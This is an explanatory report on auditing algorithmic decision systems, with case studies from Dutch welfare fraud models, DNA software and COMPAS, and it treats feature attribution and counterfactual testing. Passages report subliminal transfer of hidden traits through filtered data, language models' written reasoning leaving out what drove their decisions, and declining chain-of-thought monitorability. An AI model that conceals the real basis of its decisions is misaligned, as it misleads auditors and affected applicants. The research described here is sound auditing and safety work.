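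Getting the material took almost two years, according to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology. Rotterdam handed over the code and eventually the model, but refused on privacy grounds to release the training data. It sent charts of each variable instead, and the file behind the charts turned out to contain the individual records, without names. The file did not include the labels.

The records covered too few young people. A representative file of that size would have had about 880 people under 27, and this one had 52. Age nevertheless influenced the score nearly three times as much as the next most influential input, and being young raised the score. Even if those 52 had been a random sample of their age group, an estimate of the group's fraud rate would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for a sample of 880.

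The label also did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. About half of the people in the training file had a fraud label, whereas the city's random checks found violations in about 21 per cent of cases. Many of the records came from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups. An inflated fraud rate does little harm in a system that only ranks people if the inflation is the same for everyone, but tips and campaigns are unlikely to have inflated the rate equally. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of a city where tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do and more of the tips concern women. A model trained on that city's records would associate women with fraud even if they broke the rules no more often than men.

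One concern about accuracy was that many people had the language code "0", which the city admitted it did not understand. These people were over-represented among those with high scores.

The journalists also ran the model. They made one copy of the file in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, left the other entries alone, and compared the scores. The model was 1.25 times as likely to put the women in the high-risk group. In the same kind of test, it was about 2.2 times as likely to put people there if they had poor Dutch. Without labels, the journalists couldn't check whether these groups broke the rules more often. The cases that Rotterdam had picked at random would have been the best evidence, but the file didn't identify them. Rotterdam, which had suspended the model in 2021, accepted the overall findings and had come to similar conclusions itself.

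### Amsterdam's careful failure

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, used only 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted privacy officials, the consulting firm Deloitte, and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. The city's criterion for fairness was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of people in every group.

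The first version failed. On applications from 2021 and 2022, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. It did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the gap almost disappeared.

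In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the applications that should be flagged. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on Deloitte. It returned to using caseworkers, whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

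An auditor could have predicted from the training data that Smart Check would flag too many applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases were positive, 7 per cent of real cases were, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to real odds of 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Amsterdam's true figure may have been quite different, because 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share that warranted investigation. But so large a mismatch should have prompted someone to check the threshold, and Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising it would have solved this part of the problem.

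The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it could not have been predicted from the 3,400 records. Some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of 800 women and 9 per cent of 800 men, a relative difference of 22 per cent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. The actual shares may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. The label was also unreliable, because the city admitted that its staff had applied it subjectively.

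Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. The entry lists the system as "Out of use" but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, based on tests from before the pilot.

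### From the data to the model

Amsterdam's two versions came from the same 3,400 investigations, and Obermeyer and colleagues' three predictors came from the same patients. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, uses hiring to illustrate the general point that the same dataset can produce a system that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. An auditor who sees only the data can therefore at best work out which models are likely.

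Part of the reason is that equally accurate models can make different mistakes. If a model is wrong about 10 applicants in every 100, the 10 could be all self-employed, all salaried, or a mixture. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) calls this model multiplicity. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites estimates that, in the COMPAS data on reoffending, it affects the predictions for 44 per cent of defendants with linear models and 69.4 per cent with decision trees. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that even the order in which the training program reads the records had a dominant effect on how fairly neural networks treated different groups, because the networks were less certain about groups with few records.

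Auditors therefore can't tell whether a model is sound from its training data alone. The lender could have balanced, accurate data and still choose a bad label for the model to predict. Another lender might have few self-employed borrowers in its records but send every self-employed applicant to a human underwriter, so the model never decides those cases.

Multiplicity also weakens any claim by the lender that the historical records are to blame if its model turns away far more people from one group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that developers who make some effort can almost certainly find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. An auditor can ask whether the lender looked for one, and how.

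### Traits that pass through plain numbers

In all of these cases, someone who read the data closely could have found at least part of the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect, subliminal learning, that close reading can miss altogether. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The second model became more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

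The effect is strong when the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained on those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher, the numbers lost nearly all their effect. A different model represents concepts differently, so the same numbers don't shift its activations in the same direction.

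In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how far the condition holds, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
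|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared model, but it is then usually slight. There were exceptions, with a rise of up to 61 points between Pythia models that had different weights and data order.

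Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained an adapter but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on giving the student the same background instructions as in training. In one test, the student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers with those instructions and 12.9 per cent without them, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, but theirs had only 160 million weights, while Nief and colleagues' had billions.

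The signal may be detectable even though a reader would see nothing wrong with the numbers. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. An auditor who had lists from an uninstructed copy of the teacher could compare the frequencies and notice a difference, but could not tell how it would affect a student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in eight further tasks and presents a method that identifies and blocks it without making the student worse at the task.

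These experiments concern language models, so they provide little evidence about a scoring model trained on loan records. They would matter if the lender fine-tuned a chatbot on text that another AI model had written. The auditor should then ask which model wrote the text, what instructions or training that model had, and whether it shares an origin with the chatbot. Because the text may look harmless, the auditor also has to test the finished chatbot.

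### What inspecting the data still achieves

The lender's third claim is about its data, so an auditor can refute it without running the model. Even without Rotterdam's algorithm, anyone could see that 52 people were too few to support a system that relied so heavily on age. The claim that the model treated young people unfairly is separate and requires other evidence.

Inspection also helps the auditor choose what to test. Someone who had seen Rotterdam's file would know to examine the scores of people under 27 and of anyone with language code "0". When tests show a disparity, the data and the label can help explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues could propose a remedy because they knew what the algorithm predicted. Cen and colleagues add that data can show how much care a developer took, and that a person contesting a decision may be able to cite badly cleaned records.

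A careful inspection can also identify which data are missing and how to get them. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accept some losses, and record who repays. Within a year or two it would have evidence about the people its 200,000 records leave out.

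## What code, weights and explanations reveal about how a system decides

The lender's fourth claim is that its model does not decide by race or by a proxy for race. Before testing this claim, an auditor has to establish what the lender means by "decide".

### The rule, the function and the reason

People use "decision logic" to mean the written rule, which is the code and the documents that describe it. They also use it to mean the function the system computes, which pairs every possible input with an output, whether or not the results match the documents. A third meaning is the reason someone gives for a single decision, such as "we refused this customer because of her debts".

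| Sense | A claim the lender might make | What would verify it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | "Our code never reads race" | Reading the code and confirming that it produces the lender's actual decisions | Whether another input does the same work as race |
| Function | "A higher income never lowers anyone's score" | A proof from the model's structure or, failing that, tests on many inputs | Why the model behaves this way |
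| Stated reason | "We refused her because of her debts" | Lowering the debts, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the decision changes | Whether the same reason holds for anyone else |

A lender could have code that contains no reference to race, a model that refuses nearly everyone in one ethnic group because of where they live, and letters that give debt as the reason for every refusal. An auditor who read only the code would find nothing wrong.

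### What a court-ordered code review found

New York City's crime laboratory built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the lab used it in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, starting in 2011. FST follows rules written by people and contains no trained model, so it is a good test of what reading code can achieve.

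For each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, FST calculates how many times more probable the DNA findings would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if someone else had. It then multiplies the 15 ratios. A result above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. For Kevin Johnson, whom federal prosecutors accused of illegal gun possession, the result was 156 for one gun and 66 million for another.

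The laboratory had refused for years to show defence lawyers the code, which it called proprietary. One defence team wrote its own version of the program and got different answers for some samples, but couldn't tell which version was wrong. In July 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant in Johnson's case. She let the defence examine it under an order that barred them from discussing it, and lifted that order in 2017 at ProPublica's request.

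The defence experts ran their copy of FST on a sample from the laboratory's validation study and got a different ratio from the one in the study. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) recount in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* how the experts traced the difference to a function that neither the laboratory's publication nor its validation material mentioned. At each locus, the function adds up the frequencies of the detected DNA variants. If the total reaches 97 per cent in any of four population groups, the function drops the locus without alerting the user, which has the same effect as setting the locus's ratio to 1. In this sample, it dropped three loci that should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so leaving them out made the evidence look about 2.2 times weaker. Dropping only the locus with a ratio of 0.53 would have made the evidence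 look almost twice as strong.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, later ran FST with and without the function. The function dropped data in 104 of the laboratory's 439 validation samples. They compared each of 40 affected samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in it. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the function turned a correct exclusion into a false match, and in about as many it corrected a false match. Overall, it shifted results towards inclusion for non-contributors and towards exclusion for true contributors.

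Few results switched between supporting the prosecution and supporting the defense, and Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. More seriously, the laboratory had changed the program after validating it. It ran what it called a performance check, but did not repeat the full validation or tell the state commission that had approved FST. An official later said that the change did not affect the program's methodology, a claim nobody outside the laboratory could dispute until the code became public.

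Buckleton and colleagues, who are associated with the rival program STRmix, draw a different lesson. They list 18 faults in DNA programs already in use and report that all were found through testing or ordinary use, none through independent code review. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 14 of the faults were in STRmix, whose own team found most of them, and outside reviewers seldom get the chance to look. A stronger example involves EuroForMix, a program whose code is public. After noticing an odd result from it, they struggled to see the fault even when its developer directed them to the right lines. They accept that a reviewer could have found FST's hidden function by reading the code, since a comment there describes it plainly.

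It is probably best to have both the code and a working copy of the program. Running FST showed that something was wrong, and reading the code showed what it was. A New Jersey appeals court reached a similar view of TrueAllele, another DNA program, in *Pickett*. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the prosecution and the developer cited more than thirty validation studies and favourable rulings in eighteen other jurisdictions. The court still ordered the developer to produce the code, because none of that evidence addressed whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

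Validation reports don't necessarily fill the gap. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five reports in which forensic laboratories had tested such software before using it. All five could pass as compliant with the American standard, ASB 018, yet they left out details an outsider would need to verify their claims. The standard was also meant to get laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever testing had exposed failures, but none of the five reports set such limits.

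### Formulas that people can read

FST's hidden function was visible in the code because a programmer had written it as a rule. The code for a neural network contains few rules of that kind. It mostly multiplies numbers by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Two lenders could run identical code with different weights and make opposite decisions about the same applicant. An auditor can therefore read all of the code without learning whether the model treats renters harshly.

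Reading the code is still worthwhile because many steps in a decision happen outside the network. Code sets the cut-off score, fills in missing incomes, discards records that look faulty and may overrule the model in certain cases. Any of these steps could contain a surprise like the one in FST.

Reading a points-based formula reveals nearly everything about how it decides. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It has five lines, three about past arrests and two about age. With no earlier arrests, a 22-year-old scores 1 point (a 50.0 per cent risk), a 30-year-old scores 0 (26.9 per cent) and a 45-year-old scores −1 (11.9 per cent). Anyone can see that age alone moves the estimate by 38 percentage points, and can object to it. Although the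 formula is easy to read, a computer selected its lines and points from data by solving a difficult optimisation problem.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like this one instead of opaque models with added explanations. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any useful explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person reading it can't tell which. An explanation can also predict the model's output well while relying on different inputs. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A simpler model that uses race might reproduce its scores fairly accurately, but "you scored high because you are Black" would be a false account of the calculation.

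Rudin disputes the common claim that opaque models are more accurate, arguing that the difference is often insignificant when the data are tables of meaningful inputs, such as income and debt. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and the researchers gained more by understanding their results and correcting the data. Three rules about age, sex and past offences matched the accuracy of COMPAS, the court tool whose formula is a trade secret. But a difference of one percentage point would affect 1,000 decisions for a lender with 100,000 applicants, and Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages with images. The case for readable models is strong for the lender's loan records and much weaker for a system that processes medical scans or free text.

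Other objections are that a company can't easily charge for a formula that fits on a card, and that a good one takes more expertise to build. Rudin accepts both points and thinks policy would have to change the incentives. A company might also fear that applicants would learn to game a published formula. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, such as paying off debt. A lender with good reasons to keep its formula from the public can still show it to an auditor.

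Rudin has proposed requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one is on the same task. The lender's auditor could check that figure by testing both models on the same past applications. If a points formula did equally well, the lender would have to explain why it needed anything else. A readable formula can still contain proxies for race, though, and the auditor needs other data to find them.

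### Dividing the credit for a decision

If the lender keeps its opaque model, it will probably offer the auditor feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the credit for an output. The most common kind comes from a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members. Imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time and noting how much the model's expected output changes with each. The change depends on what is already known, so the method averages over every possible order. For input i out of d inputs:

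credit(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so calculating v(S) requires filling them in, and the formula doesn't specify how. The conditional version draws the missing values from people who share the applicant's known details. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, ignoring any connection with the known details.

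An extreme case, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use in abstract form, shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the lender's applicants live north of a river and half live south. Everyone in the north belongs to an ethnic minority and nobody in the south does. Each record has two entries, "north" and "minority", which are both 1 or both 0. The model reads only "north". It outputs 1, meaning refusal, for people in the north and 0 for everyone else. For a refused applicant from the north, the expected outputs are:

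| What is known | Conditional version | Interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "North" is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Minority" is 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, so each order counts for half. In the conditional version, revealing "minority" before "north" raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing it afterwards adds nothing. The credit for "minority" is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, and "north" also gets 0.25 by the same arithmetic. In the interventional version, revealing "minority" never changes the expected output, so it gets 0. Revealing "north" adds 0.5 in either order, so it gets 0.5.

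Two accepted methods therefore give opposite results on whether the model used ethnicity. A lender could cite the interventional result to show that its model ignores ethnicity, and a refused applicant could cite the conditional result to show that it doesn't. Both calculations are correct. The interventional method measures how each input affects the model's calculation, which never uses the "minority" entry. The conditional method measures how much knowing an input helps predict the model's output, and knowing that someone belongs to the minority does tell you that this model will refuse them.

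Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version because an input the model ignores can't have caused its output. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that, in a fairness check using the conditional version, a developer who had properly excluded a forbidden input might still see it receive a large credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice should depend on the purpose. Neither version is enough to check the lender's fourth claim, which covers proxies. The interventional version would clear a model that used them to sort people perfectly by ethnicity. The conditional version would flag ethnicity in that model, but it would also flag a harmless input that happened to correlate with the one the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) endorses naming the version used in each report,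 which would help any auditor.

Even when the inputs are unrelated and the versions agree, the credits can be uninformative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies its inputs, each of which averages zero. Every input then gets equal credit, whatever its value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

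Calculating the credits exactly is also impractical for most models. Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software estimates the credits from a random sample of them, and a second run may give a different answer. In one test with eight medical inputs, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same model and patient produced the same top three inputs in 77.0 per cent of comparisons with the interventional version and 83.9 per cent with the conditional one. A lender that lists the top three reasons for a refusal could therefore give the same person different reasons if it ran the software again.

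An auditor should not accept an explanation screen as evidence that human review works, though the lender might argue that attributions help its staff catch the model's mistakes. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley attribution with no explanation, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

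### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and has only the attribution for income to go on. A test of this kind has a sensitivity, the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and a specificity, the chance of correctly finding it absent. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and any strategy of pure guessing makes them add up to 1. The theorem states that, in the worst case, no test based on such attributions can do better:

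sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

It applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average one. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it credits each input as if that input's function were the whole model. Shapley attribution has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

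The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison population includes some people outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and very differently elsewhere, for instance by joining straight lines with different slopes. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

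To see why the theorem holds, suppose two models use only income. Both give a 10 per cent risk of default at the applicant's income of $30,000, and both average 12 per cent over all applicants. Any complete method must credit income with −2 points in both models. But near $30,000, the risk could fall with income in one model and rise in the other. The attribution depends on the output at that income and the average over all applicants, which don't determine the slope.

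This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley attribution and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the applicant's inputs did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but also failed in many cases. The theorem doesn't cover models restricted to straight-line formulas, where attributions do reveal the direction of each effect, but an auditor can already read that direction from the formula.

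A developer can deliberately make an explanation misleading, so an auditor should test any explanation the auditee provides.

### Changing one input at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method. To find out whether a change in income would alter the decision, the auditor changes the income and runs the model again. For a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate L, they calculate how often n random tries within a distance δ would detect an effect of at least size ε:

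sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

If the auditor varies one input by up to 5 per cent, looks for a 1 per cent change in the output and takes L to be 1, each try has a 40 per cent chance of success. With five tries, the auditor finds the effect 92 per cent of the time, and the test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. Reaching the same detection rate for an effect that may depend on ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 tries, which a computer can run quickly if the lender allows it.

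Such tests show exactly how the function responds to a changed input, but proxies make it difficult to choose which input to change. Changing only the "minority" entry in the river example would never alter a decision, because the model doesn't use it. Changing "north" would alter every decision, but the lender might reply that people in the north default more often for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The auditor can check this in ordinary data by comparing people of the same ethnicity in different postcodes. If postcode doesn't predict repayment within any ethnic group, any predictive power it has on its own comes from differences between the groups. This check is impossible in the river example because no minority applicant lives in the south.

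Changing one input at a time can also miss proxies that work together. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has at least two of three features: a northern postcode, a certain kind of first name and a degree from a certain college. If the auditor changes only one feature of an applicant who has all three, the other two remain and the refusal stands. Each test correctly finds no effect, yet changing any two features together would reverse the decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit on attributions. Scores for single inputs can't represent some very simple functions of correlated inputs, but scores for groups of inputs can.

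The auditor could instead change every input that would differ if the applicant belonged to another ethnic group. That would include the name and perhaps the postcode, but whether it should include income is debatable. If past discrimination lowered the applicant's income, leaving income unchanged hides part of the disadvantage. But changing it means counting it as a fault in the model when it rates a poorer applicant as a worse risk, even though that rating may be accurate. Statistics can't settle this, so the audit criterion has to specify which inputs the auditor may change.

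An auditor can test a language model by varying the text of an application. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automated this for hiring, loans and university admissions. One AI model read 30 applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. The system then wrote two versions of each application, one with an attribute and one without, and asked the audited model to decide on both. A statistical test compared how often the audited model approved only the version with the attribute and how often it approved only the version without it.

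Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500. Gemma 3 27B approved applications that suggested fluent English 4.8 points more often. Five of the seven models favoured women in some version of the loan test. The researchers don't call these effects discrimination, since some might be legitimate.

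Rewriting text to change one attribute can change another, since making an applicant sound less fluent may also make them sound less educated. An automatic check for such flaws discarded 42 per cent of the proposed attributes, but some flawed pairs probably got through. The method also can't find a bias based on an attribute the model didn't suggest. In a trial, it found 85 per cent of the secret biases the researchers had planted, but the researchers had supplied the attributes to test.

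### Reasons that a language model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors may be tempted to use it as evidence because it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it includes what actually drove the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

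Results from 2026 vary with which text researchers examine and how they score it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a study of 12 openly available models that found keywords related to the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An auditor who sees only the answers would therefore miss most of what the models wrote about the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same outputs in two ways. Overall faithfulness was 69.7 per cent when scored by an AI judge and 82.6 per cent when scored by a process that began with keywords. A keyword can appear without the model admitting that it relied on the hint, which may explain some of the gap. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that involved social pressure, such as a user's opinion, than hints that involved breaking a rule.

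The paired applications show the same thing as the artificial hints, but in decisions that resemble real ones. Arcuschin and colleagues reported an attribute only if the models cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where it changed the decision. In the religion example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4 per cent of those cases. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, and only comparing them reveals that something other than the stated reasons made the difference.

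An attribute can also influence a decision when the model's written reasoning mentions it. Race and gender often appeared in Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning, sometimes in statements that they were irrelevant to the loan. The method counted these mentions as disclosure, so it may have missed cases where the attribute still changed the decision. Auditors can use written reasoning to find influences worth testing, but they should give little weight to a statement that an attribute had no effect.

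Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions for relying on it. The model must need written reasoning to do the task, and the text must be readable and match the computation. Someone checking the text must also be able to spot harmful behaviour, and do so better than by watching the model's actions alone. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said the model could do many more tasks without writing anything down. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

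Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about these conditions. Each of their five indicators had appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company reported all five, and the figures came mostly from the companies' own private tests. They want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design. They are concerned with dangerous behaviour in advanced systems, but the condition that the task must require written reasoning matters even more for a lender. A current model can probably approve or refuse a loan from a one-page application without written reasoning, in which case any reasoning it does write may have little to do with the decision.

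### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a language model's activations can look for influences on its decisions that its written reasoning leaves out. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a hiring experiment. Adding realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, produced differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates by race or gender. The models could infer these attributes from clues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning showed no sign that these attributes had influenced the decisions.

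The researchers then found directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was running. The differences usually fell below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent, and the models performed about as well on other tasks. This is better evidence than an attribution or a written reason, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It also partly solves the problem of proxies. The edit could remove the model's inference about race whether it came from a name, a college or both, so nobody had to list every clue in advance.

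To use this method, the auditor must know which attribute to look for and have examples from which to find its direction. If the edit makes no difference, the model may be unbiased, or the auditor may have found the wrong direction. A proxy can also influence decisions without the model representing race, as when a small scoring model gives a high weight to a postcode. In that case there is nothing to neutralise, and the auditor has to compare outcomes between groups instead.

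Newer tools are meant to reduce the need to know in advance what to look for. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a "natural language autoencoder", which translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. An auditor could check these for mentions of race, as they would the written reasoning. But another trained model produces the sentences, so they need checking too, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) disputes that such translations amount to explanations. Tools that read activations also had mixed results in Sheshadri and colleagues' hidden-behaviour tests. If a translated activation mentions an applicant's ethnicity, the auditor should still edit the activation or the application and see whether the decision changes.

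## What can be learned from the system's results

The lender's fifth claim is that its error rates and approval rates fall within limits set beforehand. An auditor can check the approval rates without the code, the weights or any explanation from the lender. The auditor needs only a list of decisions and each person's group, which an outsider can sometimes get from court records or from one of the developer's customers. In the simulated audits by Goyal, Cen and Ho, outputs alone were nearly enough to measure the gap between two groups.

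To calculate error rates, auditors also need to know what happened to each person after the decision. Records of these outcomes are often incomplete, and for some people the outcome can never be known.

### Rates and ratios

In the table below, a tool "flags" someone when it predicts that they will default, reoffend or fall ill.

| Measure | Meaning | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of a group that gets the job, loan or place | Everyone's decision |
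| False-positive rate | Among people who did not go on to default, the share the tool flagged | Everyone's decision and outcome |
| False-negative rate | Among people who did default, the share the tool failed to flag | Everyone's decision and outcome |
| Predictive value | Among people the tool flagged, the share who did default | The outcomes of the people it flagged |

The false-positive rate and the predictive value are easy to confuse. If a tool flags 100 borrowers and 60 of them default, its predictive value is 60 per cent. The other 40 are false positives, but the false-positive rate depends on how many borrowers repay in total. It is 40 per cent if 100 repay and 4 per cent if 1,000 do.

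The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a hiring tool screens 500 applicants from each of two groups and selects 100 from one and 85 from the other. The selection rates are 20 and 17 per cent, so the impact ratio is 17/20, or 0.85, and the tool appears to pass.

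If the auditor wants to know how the tool will treat future applicants, these 1,000 people are only a sample. The usual approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − 0.20)/100 + (1 − 0.17)/85] ≈ 0.133

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.10 (0.85 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.133)). The data are therefore consistent with a tool that selects the second group at two-thirds of the first group's rate, and with one that slightly favours the second group. If the ratio stayed at 0.85, the auditor would need about 9,300 applicants from each group before the whole interval lay above 0.8.

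Small samples can also make an even-handed tool look biased. If a tool selects 20 per cent of everyone and the auditor tests it on 100 applicants from each group, chance alone will put the impact ratio below 0.8 about four times in ten. An impact ratio is therefore hard to interpret without a confidence interval or the underlying counts.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's investigation of the court tool COMPAS used records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who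 did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, based its reply on predictive value, which was the same for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed this for every cut-off of 4 or higher. The error rates were still unequal at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics had called too low.

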